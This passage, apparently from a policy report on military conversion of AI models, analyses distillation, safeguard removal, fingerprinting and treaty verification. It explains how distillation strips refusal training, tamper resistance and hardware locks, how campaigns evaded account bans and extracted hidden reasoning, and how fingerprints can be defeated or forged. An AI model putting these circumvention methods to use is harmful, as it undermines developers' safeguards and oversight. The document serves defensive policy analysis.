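L(θ_S) = − Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1); θ_S)

where x_t is the next token in the teacher's answer and p is the probability that the student, with weights θ_S, gives to that token. This is ordinary fine-tuning on text that happens to come from another model, like EdgeRunner's question-and-answer records.

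Someone who can see the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token v can also train the student to match them all, by minimising

KL = Σ p_T(v) · log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)]

where p_T is the teacher's probability and p_S the student's. This gives the student more to learn from at each step, because a finished answer contains only the tokens that the teacher chose. Developers of closed models have a reason to hide these probabilities. Anyone who has downloaded a released model can read them all.

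### What the student learns

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show the difference between copying a model's behaviour and copying what its weights contain. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs on both English and Korean text almost exactly matched those of the English-only model. They also trained a randomly initialised student to match the English-only model's outputs.

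All three models now behaved alike. But during 500 steps of fine-tuning on Korean, the bilingual model recovered the language quickly, while the student learned it about as slowly as the model that had never seen Korean. The results were similar when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division. The student had copied the teacher's behaviour without acquiring any hidden ability.

Distillation should remove tamper resistance in the same way. Methods such as TAR and SOPHON arrange a model's weights so that further training works poorly, and nothing in the model's answers to ordinary questions should push a student's weights into a similar arrangement. This is an inference, since Lee and colleagues did not test a tamper-resistant teacher, but it is hard to see how the student would acquire the resistance.

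A student model can learn refusals because they appear in the teacher's outputs, but the state can leave them out of the training data. Students often fail to inherit a teacher's safe behaviour anyway, according to *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025).

A student model cannot learn facts from a teacher model that lacks them. If a developer has filtered virology out of a model's training data, another model will not learn virology by training on its answers. For the same reason, a civilian model cannot supply a government's weapons records.

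General reasoning does pass to the student model, however, and it may matter more. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes internal research in which distilling a frontier model helped a student model progress towards dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject. Anthropic gives no figures, and it has a commercial interest in discouraging people from copying its models. But the finding is plausible, and it would mean that a state could collect harmless answers and add the specialist knowledge itself.

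A teacher model's refusals can still get in the way of copying a particular skill. Before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, its researchers tried to collect solutions to hacking problems from Anthropic's Claude Fable. According to Anthropic, Fable's safeguards made the results so much worse that the researchers gave up. They switched to another American company's leading model and an older Claude model, both of which they judged to have weaker safeguards. Even so, GLM-5.3 was very good at hacking.

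### Copying a protected released model

A state that has downloaded a protected model can run it on its own computers, collect as many answers as it likes, and train a second model on them. Whether the second model also has the protection depends on the safeguard.

| Safeguard on the teacher | Effect on the student |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | None, if the state leaves refusals out of the training data |
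| Tamper resistance or non-fine-tunable learning | Probably none |
| Unlearning | The student lacks the knowledge too |
| Data filtering | The student lacks the knowledge too |
| Hardware lock | None, since the student's weights are an ordinary file |

Distillation is therefore a poor way to get round unlearning. A state would do better to fine-tune the original model, which probably still contains the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. But distillation works well against tamper resistance and hardware locks if the state can afford a suitable student model.

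Starting the student from random weights would save little compared with training a model from scratch. It would be much cheaper to start from an unprotected model that already has most of the teacher's ability. Distillation would then only have to supply the remaining ability, which at present amounts to a few months of progress at most.

This could take little computing, by a rough estimate. If a state collected 1.6 million answers, as many as EdgeRunner's military records, at 2,000 tokens each, it would have 3.2 billion tokens. If both models use 100 billion weights per token, as in the earlier example, training the student once on these answers would take about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1,300 H100-hours. Producing the answers takes a third as many operations, but chips generate text much less efficiently than they train, so it might take 4,000 hours or more. At $2 an hour, the whole job would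 cost about $11,000.

That estimate leaves out the cost of staff, failed attempts and any further training. Nobody has shown that 1.6 million answers would close the gap between two frontier models, and the number could be far too low. Even at a hundred times the cost, distillation would be cheaper than training from scratch. If a state picks the cheapest of its four routes, distillation therefore limits how much tamper resistance can add to the cost of conversion, even if nobody can break the safeguard.

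### Drawing abilities from closed models

A state can also train its own model on answers collected from a closed model through the developer's public service. The closed model may be better than any released model, but its developer can see the questions and cut off the account that sends them.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Reuters found evidence of this in more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Qwen2.5-72B, an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights.

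This is a tiny dataset. At 2,000 tokens per example, one pass over it would take about six and a half H100-hours and cost $13. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use from one expensive query, since a team can keep a good answer and train on it as often as it likes.

Later projects were more systematic. In 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then scoring and refining it for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan described teaching a smaller model to organise teams of AI agents, using plans that GPT-4o wrote for such teams.

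Some of this work is military. An earlier Reuters review covered more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, including material compiled by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army were using answers from leading American models to train small, specialised models that could run locally. They obtained military models without having the American models' weights. The papers show that the practice is common among these researchers, but a published paper or patent is weak evidence that a system is in service.

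American companies have reported much larger campaigns by commercial developers. In February 2026 The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks* described a single campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The numbers that Anthropic published in September were larger still:

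| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Alibaba's total is more than 90 times the number of records that EdgeRunner used, but an exchange is not the same as a training example. Z.ai used most of its roughly 3 million exchanges in one ten-day period to tidy up answers it had already collected. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showed the customers Claude's replies. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of them for training.

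OpenAI has described a campaign that began in July and aimed to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators obtained the reasoning by manipulating their conversations with the models, not by breaking the company's encryption. OpenAI counted 16,000 extraction requests from 4,000 accounts (Downing, 2026, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*). It linked part of the campaign to Moonshot AI but offered no hard evidence (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*).

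Abilities that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai copy from a closed model can end up in the weights they publish, so a third country can gain those abilities without querying an American company's model.

### The dispute between Washington and Beijing

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). They also called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies develop models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

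China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique. In July the ministry had said that many American companies distil Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). That month US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

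The Chinese officials have a point about the technique. AsiaOne notes that distillation is not illegal and is common elsewhere, and Anthropic calls it a legitimate training method. Anthropic objects to the use of false identities and stolen payment cards, and to breaches of its terms, which bar customers from training competing models without permission. OpenAI has similar terms. A breach of contract is a weak basis for one government to complain to another, and a treaty meant to stop distillation for military purposes would have to ban it explicitly.

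The two sides also disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason these models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The counts of exchanges cannot settle this, because they don't show how good the Chinese models would have been without those exchanges.

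Reuters found that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing, but can preserve selected skills in a smaller system. Distillation could therefore still serve an army that wants only those skills.

### Defences for closed models

Developers of closed models defend against distillation in three main ways. They try to identify and ban accounts that collect answers for training, they hide the model's reasoning, and they can alter its answers so that models trained on them learn less.

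Developers look for accounts that share payment methods, network addresses or patterns of use, and may ask customers they suspect to prove their identity. Banning accounts one at a time achieves little, because new ones appear within hours. Just Security describes a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones to make the distillation harder to spot. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them and ban them together. But when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

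A teacher model's reasoning is especially useful for training a student model because it includes the steps to an answer, so many services give customers only a summary of it. Developers keep having to strengthen this defence, as the campaigns against Claude and OpenAI's models show.

Antidistillation sampling, the method that Savani and colleagues propose, changes how the service picks each token. The service keeps two copies of a small stand-in student. One is normal, and the other has slightly altered weights that make it worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics. The service then picks the next token v with probability proportional to

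exp[log p_T(v)/τ + λ · Δ(v)]

Here p_T(v) is the teacher's usual probability for that token and τ sets how random the choice is. Δ(v) is high when the worse copy gives the token a higher probability than the normal copy does, so training on that token should make a student worse. The developer sets λ, the strength of the effect.

Savani and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-weight teacher and a 3-billion-weight student from a different model family than the stand-in. The teacher could still solve 70% of mathematics problems while producing answers that left the student worse than before distillation. When they instead made the teacher's choices more random, its accuracy had to fall to 20% before the student's performance dropped as much.

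Honest customers still get a much worse model. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) examined the same method and reports that a 40% loss in the student's accuracy comes with a 20% loss in the teacher's. Few companies could sell a model after doing that to it. They could instead alter the answers only for accounts they already suspect, which is close to what the American agencies recommend. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) also found that defences that look effective immediately after distillation can fade once the student is trained further.

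Even so, there are signs that the defences work to some extent. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November 2026, but had not released it by 26 November. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai then hoped to release it by the end of the year, but new American limits on renting chips abroad could delay it until 2027.

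A person familiar with Moonshot likewise said that the safeguards had slowed its work. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company responded by distilling Google's and Meta's models, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. These accounts come from a few anonymous people, and the safeguards only partly explain Z.ai's delay. They suggest that two companies' defences can delay a well-funded developer by some weeks or months, but also that the developer will look for a less well-defended model to distil.

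### Why these defences do not protect released models

All of these defences require the developer to control access to the model. A state that has downloaded the weights needs no account, and nobody can see its questions or limit their number. It can also read the model's full reasoning and all of its output probabilities. Antidistillation sampling does not help either, because it is part of the software that runs the model, and the state can use its own software.

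A hardware lock could restore some control, because if the weights only work inside an enclave, the approved software could hide the model's reasoning, alter its answers or limit how many it gives in a day. But a busy hospital or software company might need millions of answers, so the limit would have to be high, and a state with several machines could pool their answers. If the machines worked offline, the developer also couldn't notice that thousands of them were answering the same kind of question.

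An agreement could still call on the providers of closed models to defend them against distillation, which would make the best teachers hard to use. It would not stop a state from using a released teacher that is a few months older.

### Distillation as a way to remove knowledge

Developers can also use distillation to make a safeguard more durable. Because a student model copies only its teacher's behaviour, a developer can suppress unwanted knowledge in a model, distil that model into a fresh one and release only the student.

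Lee and colleagues applied three unlearning methods, including RMU, and distilled each treated model into a student that started from random weights. The students relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning, and some were almost as slow as a model trained on filtered data. The result depended on how well the unlearning had worked. In the arithmetic test, RMU left the treated model with only 62% accuracy on the skills it was supposed to keep, and its student was less resistant to relearning than the others.

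Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the treated model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_treated + α · β · N

where N is random noise, β sets its size and α sets how much of the original model to destroy. When α and β are both 1, nothing of the original is left. A higher α makes the removal more durable but means more training to restore the model's useful abilities.

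At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the durability of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute. Only 0.01% of the pretraining data needed labels, whereas a filter has to sort all of it. The saving in compute may be smaller, because the 60–80% figure is based on training steps, and each step also requires running the teacher. If the teacher is as large as the student, that adds about a third to the compute per step, which would bring the total to 80–107% of retraining. The saving in labels is more useful, particularly to a developer who has already trained a large model on unfiltered data.

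The evidence is weaker for weapons knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a released Google model with 2 billion weights, and tested it on the biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP. The model resisted relearning better than it did after unlearning alone, but its general-knowledge score fell by about 5%, and some other methods achieved a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute these results to too little training, since they were able to distil on only 0.015% as much text as Google had used in pretraining.

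Many developers already make their smaller models by distilling larger ones. Before distilling, they could apply unlearning to a copy of the larger model at little extra cost, and keep the complete model on their own servers. A state that downloaded the smaller model would then have to teach it the missing subject, as it would with a model trained on filtered data.

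## Whether fingerprints can tie a military system to the released model it came from

A fingerprint is a feature of a model, natural or planted, that lets someone recognise its descendants. If a state fine-tunes a released model for military use, the military version keeps most of the original weights, slightly changed, and an inspector who obtained it could compare the two models. Distilling the released model instead produces a model with new weights.

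A fingerprint could help an agreement even though it wouldn't prevent conversion. Other governments have little chance of catching a one-week conversion in progress, but a fingerprint can last as long as the state that converted the model keeps using it. If other governments obtained the model years later, they could still prove where it came from. That would raise the overall chance of exposure, and deterrence depends on that chance.

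### Comparing the weights

Training starts from random weights, and traces of those random numbers survive in the finished model. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use these traces to test whether two models had separate random starts. Their basic test needs the weights of both models. It relies on the fact that anyone can reorder a model's hidden units (the small computing elements inside a layer) without changing its answers:

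1. Measure how similar the weights of models A and B are, position by position.
2. Reorder A's hidden units at random and measure again, T times in all.
3. Count the reordered copies that are at least as similar to B as the original A is.

If the models are unrelated, A's original order has no special connection with B and should do no better than the shuffled ones. If B descends from A, the original order fits much better. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this striking by chance, is

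p = (1 + number of reordered copies at least as similar to B) / (T + 1)

With 99 copies, p cannot fall below 1%. A faster version pairs each hidden unit in A with the most similar one in B and checks whether the paired units are in the same position. It can produce p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 public models of the same design and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the descendants had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than ten times the highest estimate for EdgeRunner's military fine-tuning. The tests also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Meta's Llama 2-70B. Because the p-values are exact, the tester can set the false-positive rate (the share of unrelated pairs wrongly flagged as related) as low as necessary.

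A state can defeat the exact test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which takes almost no compute, so the absence of a match is very weak evidence that a system did not come from the released model. A match is still strong evidence that it did, however the state changed its model. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test to deal with shuffling. It compares two sets of weights that a state would have to shuffle together to keep the model working, and it still recognised a descendant after they had retrained part of any one layer from scratch. But the second test has no mathematical guarantee, and its reliability rests only on good results from 141 pairs of unrelated models.

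Other methods that need the weights vary in how reliably they detect related models. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) compared five of them on a standard collection, which *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes as 149 models built from seven base models. At thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, the methods found between 37% and 100% of related pairs. Heavy fine-tuning lowers the scores of some older methods, according to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), whose own method gave similarities close to 1 for every fine-tuned model the paper tested.

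Compression and merging are less of an obstacle than one might expect. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, describe a tool that samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's weights. A copy of the model Mistral-7B compressed to about 4 bits per weight scored 0.998 for similarity with the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. Merging combines the weights of several models, usually by something close to a weighted average, so the tool looks for the shares α that best fit

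y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … , with the shares adding up to 1

where y is the sample from the merged model and each x is the sample from a possible parent. For one merge with published shares of 36%, 34% and 30%, the tool recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. It needs a list of possible parents, though, and it found no match for a model whose developer had stretched it from 32 layers to 48.

Weight comparison cannot detect distillation, because the student has none of the teacher's weights. The benchmark in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) counts distilled students as unrelated to their teachers, so a test that linked them would score lower.

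### Planting secret prompts

A developer can also plant a fingerprint before release and look for it later by asking questions:

1. Write many prompts that look like ordinary questions.
2. Choose a sensible but unusual answer to each. Asked for Germany's official language, for example, the model might reply "Deutsch".
3. Fine-tune the model to give these answers, while keeping the rest of its behaviour close to the original.
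4. After release, put the prompts to a suspect model and count the matches.

The tester needs only the suspect model's answers, not its weights. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced an early fingerprint of this kind and claimed that it persists even after extensive fine-tuning. Two retests from January 2026 gave different results. In *KinGuard* (2026), the fingerprint was unreliable after fine-tuning and soon disappeared when the model was merged with another. In *DNF* (2026), it survived fine-tuning completely and held up well in merging, while a competing scheme fell to 0% after fine-tuning. The results may differ because *DNF* used only 5,000 examples from each of two datasets, while *KinGuard* made two passes over datasets of up to 52,000. Both used far less data than EdgeRunner's 1.6 million records.

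Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted as many as 24,576 prompts in a model with 8 billion weights without much loss of ability. When they planted 1,024, about 77% survived ordinary fine-tuning, and when they planted 8,192, over 60% did. They also proved a limit on false positives:

false-positive rate ≤ exp[−(2/M) · (m − M/k)²]

M is the number of prompts the tester uses, m is the number of matches an accusation requires, and k is the number of unusual answers the developer chose from at random. With 100 prompts, 60 required matches and k = 3, the limit is below one in a million. This holds only if the developer has kept its choices secret.

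Nasery and colleagues assume that each fingerprint prompt works for only one test, because whoever runs the model can then filter it out. At 100 prompts per test, 1,024 prompts would be enough for ten tests.

Developers can plant other marks, called watermarks, such as a faint pattern of noise in the weights or a statistical pattern in the text the model writes. Casper and colleagues report that text watermarks can become undetectable after compression, fine-tuning, merging or pruning (deleting some of the weights). Some noise patterns are hard to remove but don't survive distillation. Researchers have begun to test planted fingerprints more harshly. The tests in *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) include compression to 4 bits and the removal of up to half of the weights. But no standard test applies several changes in a row, as a state trying to hide a model's origin probably would.

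### Comparing outputs

Even if the developer planted no fingerprint and the tester cannot see the weights, a model's ordinary answers may show which model it came from. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test in which the suspect model and its possible parent receive up to a few thousand random prompts. The tester records the first token of each reply and calculates how often the two models agree, then does the same for the suspect and a set of unrelated control models. The tester concludes that the suspect came from the possible parent only if their agreement is significantly higher than the suspect's agreement with every control, at an overall significance level of 5%.

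On more than 600 models, the test found 80–90% of the true descendants, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct. Using more prompts found more descendants but also produced more false matches, because the test began to pick up similarities unrelated to descent. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four controls, chosen at random, fewer than 10% of the reported matches were correct on the more varied of two collections. None of the suspect models had been altered to hide its origin.

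A more basic problem is that outputs are a poor guide to ancestry. Zhu and colleagues found that Code Llama's predictions differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than the predictions of two unrelated models did. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers a test that gives exact p-values from outputs, but the tester needs the original developer's training data, which many companies would be reluctant to disclose.

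Output tests are also the main hope for detecting distillation. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) finds that detection is quite difficult when the tester has only the student model, and easier when the tester also has an earlier version of it. Inspectors would rarely have two versions of a secret military model.

| | Comparing weights | Planted prompts | Comparing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
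| What the tester needs | Both models' weights | The secret prompts and the suspect's answers | Both models' answers, and control models |
| False positives | As low as the tester chooses, with the exact test | Below one in a million, with 60 matches required in 100 | 5–10% of accusations wrong |
| Fine-tuning | Survives 750 billion tokens | From 0% to 100% survival, depending on the scheme | 80–90% of descendants found |
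| Distillation | Not detectable | Unlikely to survive unless the student trains on the planted answers | Difficult |

### How sure an accuser would have to be

Suppose inspectors have one captured model and 1,000 released models that might be its parent. A test with a 1% false-positive rate will flag about ten unrelated models. If the true parent is among the 1,000 and the test always detects it, the inspectors will have about eleven candidates, each with about a 9% chance of being the parent.

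To keep the chance of even one false match below x over N comparisons, it is enough for each comparison to have a false-positive rate of x/N. For a 1% chance over 1,000 comparisons, that is one in 100,000. An agreement between states would probably need to be stricter. If inspectors examined 50 systems over the years, each against 1,000 models, and the parties would tolerate a one-in-1,000 chance of a single false match, the rate would have to be

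0.001 / (50 × 1,000) = 2 × 10⁻⁸

or one in 50 million. The exact weight test can easily meet this. Planted prompts can too, if the accuser requires 65 matches in 100 instead of 60. The output test of Nikolić and colleagues is nowhere near it.

A good benchmark result cannot establish such a low false-positive rate. Bin Adil and Aamir had no false positives in 107 comparisons of unrelated models, which they rightly describe as no errors at this scale. A test with a true false-positive rate of 2.8% would do as well about one time in twenty, and it would flag about 28 of every 1,000 unrelated models. Showing a rate of one in 50 million by testing alone would take about 150 million unrelated pairs without a false positive, so the guarantee has to be derived mathematically.

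*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) narrows a long list of candidates to a short one that contains every true relative with a chosen probability. This is useful for an investigation, but to make an accusation, the parties need a guarantee that the list contains no unrelated model.

Even a very small p-value rules out only coincidence. If there is a 1% chance that somebody swapped the file, or that the captured computer belonged to another army, the accusation has about a 1% chance of being wrong, however closely the weights match. Inspectors would then do better to work on the custody of the evidence than on the statistics.

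A dispute over two Chinese companies' models illustrates the problem. In July 2025, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) presented a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' patterns of variation across layers as evidence that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied the claim. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the correlation for days before anyone compared it with the usual range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. The anonymous accusers' analysis then went offline, and no neutral party could repeat it.

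Governments would have even less reason to trust each other's analysis. An agreement could reduce the problem by naming the test, the threshold and at least two neutral laboratories in advance. Bin Adil and Aamir treat a false accusation as the worst possible failure, and their tool gives no verdict when the evidence is only suggestive. Its strongest verdict is that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another model. When writing the agreement, the parties would have to settle whether such a finding legally proves a breach.

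### Getting hold of a secret model

All of these tests require someone to read the suspect model's weights or ask it questions. A military model normally runs on a closed network, so evidence would have to come from an inspection, a captured machine or a leak.

In an inspection, the state would not have to hand over its model. modelDNA compresses the weights it reads into a fingerprint of about 1.5 megabytes, which is far too small to reconstruct the model from, and inspectors could take away only the fingerprint. But a state could run the tool on a permitted model instead, so inspectors would need a way to confirm that the army used the model they had sampled.

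A captured drone or vehicle might contain the weights, probably in compressed form, and weight comparison still works on compressed weights. But the army could prevent the comparison by encrypting them with the same technology that developers hope will protect locked models. Planted prompts would often be useless, since a system that picks out vehicles in a video cannot answer written questions. An opponent is also unlikely to capture a large planning model that runs in a data centre in the army's own country.

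The Miqu case shows that a leaked file can be enough to show which released model it came from. But it may be hard to prove that the file came from the army in question, especially if the source must stay anonymous.

### What descent would prove

Evidence of descent shows which released model a military system is related to, but not who converted it. An army might have downloaded a version that a company in another country had already fine-tuned. Zhu and colleagues' tests also cannot distinguish a parent model from a sibling, so two models that match may both descend from a third.

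A match can help date the conversion. Nobody outside the developer could normally have converted a model before its release, so if the model was released after the agreement took effect, the conversion also came after. If the model was released earlier, the state could claim that it converted the model while doing so was still legal.

Military use of a freely published model may also break no rule. GLM-5.3's licence permits it. Nikolić and colleagues mention reports that Llama 3.1 was used in military operations in violation of its licence, but violating a company's licence does not in itself violate a treaty. Proof that a military system came from a particular released model would matter if the agreement banned the conversion of listed models, or if states had to declare the origin of their military models. In the second case, a fingerprint match could expose a false declaration without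 the accuser having to prove what the model was for.

Fingerprints can identify which recipient a model came from if each recipient gets a different copy, as with licensed copies of a hardware-locked model. Nasery and colleagues give each copy a different random selection of planted prompts. In their simulations with 2,048 copies, when three holders worked together to hide the source, the method almost always identified at least one of them if each copy carried about 500 prompts. The method cannot work for a public download, because everyone gets the same file.

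A careful state could keep its model from being traced by distilling the released model into another one. By the earlier estimate, the computing for this might cost as little as $11,000. Fingerprints are therefore most likely to work against a government that was in a hurry or did not expect anyone to see its model.

### Forged evidence

Ordinary error rates do not cover deliberate deception. *SELF* (2025) demonstrates a forgery against HuRef, a well-known method that found 94% of related pairs in Zhang and Goldstein's comparison. HuRef calculates a model's fingerprint from its weights and a set of input tokens. Carefully chosen tokens made Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B look like a relative of Llama 2-7B, an unrelated model, without any change to either one. The remedy is to set the inputs before anyone knows which model is under suspicion. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*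 (2025) describes another approach, in which the model's owner commits to a specific target signature.

With planted prompts, an accuser can cheat more crudely, by questioning the suspect model first and then claiming to have planted its answers. Someone who has learned another developer's prompts could also train an unrelated model to give the expected replies.

In the simplest deception, a government could fine-tune a released model on military documents, put it on a captured computer and announce that it belonged to the enemy. The government would not need to forge a fingerprint, because the weights really would derive from the released model. The lie could be exposed only by evidence about where the computer had been.

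### A register of fingerprints

A treaty could require developers to register a fingerprint before releasing a model. Fingerprints for weight comparison would need little storage, since those of the 37 base models that modelDNA uses for reference fit in 57 megabytes. The registry could also hold a digest of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. Inspectors could still make the comparison without a registry, because they can download a public model at any time. The registry would mainly give them a trusted copy and a release date that nobody could dispute.

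A register matters much more for planted prompts, because it would stop an accuser from inventing them afterwards. The developer could deposit only a cryptographic digest of the prompts and answers, keep the originals secret, and reveal a hundred or so when a case arose. An international office that held the prompts themselves would be an obvious target for spies. A state that stole the list could remove the fingerprints from its own model or plant them in another developer's.

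Registration would be new to the industry. Casper and colleagues found no mention of any technique for tracing a model's descendants in the documentation of ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025. The people who modify models don't keep good records either. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a measurement showing that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, which hosts nearly 3 million, have no documented parent. A register limited to base models above some level of ability would be far easier to maintain, and it would cover the models a military is most likely to want.

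## Whether a treaty can require safeguards before release and check them

A register of fingerprints would only record what developers had released. A treaty could also forbid them to publish a model's weights until they had added safeguards. No safeguard that researchers have tested would delay a well-equipped state for long, so the rule would mostly be a duty of good conduct, the least demanding kind of legal obligation. Even that duty would achieve little unless the parties could detect violations.

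### Three ways to write the duty

A clause can name a method:

> Each Party shall ensure that no developer under its jurisdiction publishes the weights of a covered model unless the developer has removed the material described in Annex A from the training data, using the procedure in Annex B.

Inspectors could then check whether the developer carried out the procedure, but this may reveal little about how hard the model is to convert. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss, apparently to no effect, yet this would have counted as compliance under a loosely drafted Annex B. The protection also depends on the procedure's settings. Lowering one number in TAR's objective restored nearly eight points of the model's general knowledge but weakened the protection. A developer that wanted to please its customers would choose the weakest setting the annex allowed.

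A clause can instead set a performance standard:

> No developer under a Party's jurisdiction shall publish the weights of a covered model until a test team has tried to restore every ability in Annex A and restored none. The team shall have ten specialists, twelve weeks, 100,000 H100-hours and the reference material in Annex C. An attempt succeeds if the altered model reaches the score in Annex A and keeps at least nine-tenths of its general ability.

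The last condition, which resembles the one in *TamperBench*, stops a ruined model from counting as a success. At the prices assumed earlier, the computing would cost $200,000 and the specialists about $700,000. Lambert's list of important releases averages about five a year, so testing every model of that importance would cost less than $5 million a year. For the hypothetical frontier-size model, the budget would cover an attack with ten times the share of training data used in *Deep Ignorance*, but not a hundred times.

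A pass means that this team failed with these resources, and it is easy to read too much into that. Suppose the team makes n independent attempts, each with the same unknown chance p of success, and all of them fail. The highest value of p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Even after 60 failed attempts, the chance of success on each attempt could still be about 5%. At that rate, a state that made 60 attempts of its own would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not, and a state would also bring its own data and methods.

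The third option is to refer to the state of the art:

> Each Party shall ensure that developers under its jurisdiction protect covered models, before publishing their weights, with safeguards that reflect the state of the art.

A requirement to use "state of the art" safeguards would never need amending, but governments could disagree in good faith about what it covers. For example, they could disagree about whether it includes TAR, which had the best resistance in several tests but badly damaged the models it protected. Within a country, a regulator can issue guidance on such a phrase and a court can settle what it means, but rival governments rarely have a court that both would obey. The standard might also be very low, since Casper and colleagues found that developers of leading models hardly ever report testing them against harmful fine-tuning before release.

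Of the three, the performance standard is the easiest for another government to check, because its testers can examine the finished model without the developer's training records.

All three clauses also depend on which models the treaty covers. A threshold based on training compute is simple, but the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk would have missed gpt-oss-120b, the one model whose developer deliberately tried to make it dangerous before release. At the rate assumed earlier, training that model took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the EU threshold. A threshold based on ability would identify dangerous models more accurately, but somebody would have to test each model to find out whether the treaty covered it.

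### Who would run the test

Developers have the skills and weights needed to test their models' safeguards, but they want their models to pass. Their home government may also want this. If its testers found a cheap way to restore a model's weapons knowledge, the government could report that they had found none, allow the release and keep the method for its own laboratories. This is plausible, given that the United States kept its 1962 plutonium test secret for 15 years.

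At least two teams from governments that distrust each other should test each model. Either team could hide a successful attack, but it would risk that the other team had found the same one. A third team from a country with no military AI programme would make collusion even harder.

Foreign testers would need the weights before release. Sharing them early would be less risky for the company than for the developer of a closed model, because the company plans to release them to everyone within weeks. The testers' methods are more sensitive than the weights, since a full report of a successful attack would show others how to convert the model. Testers could report only the cost of the attack and the score it reached.

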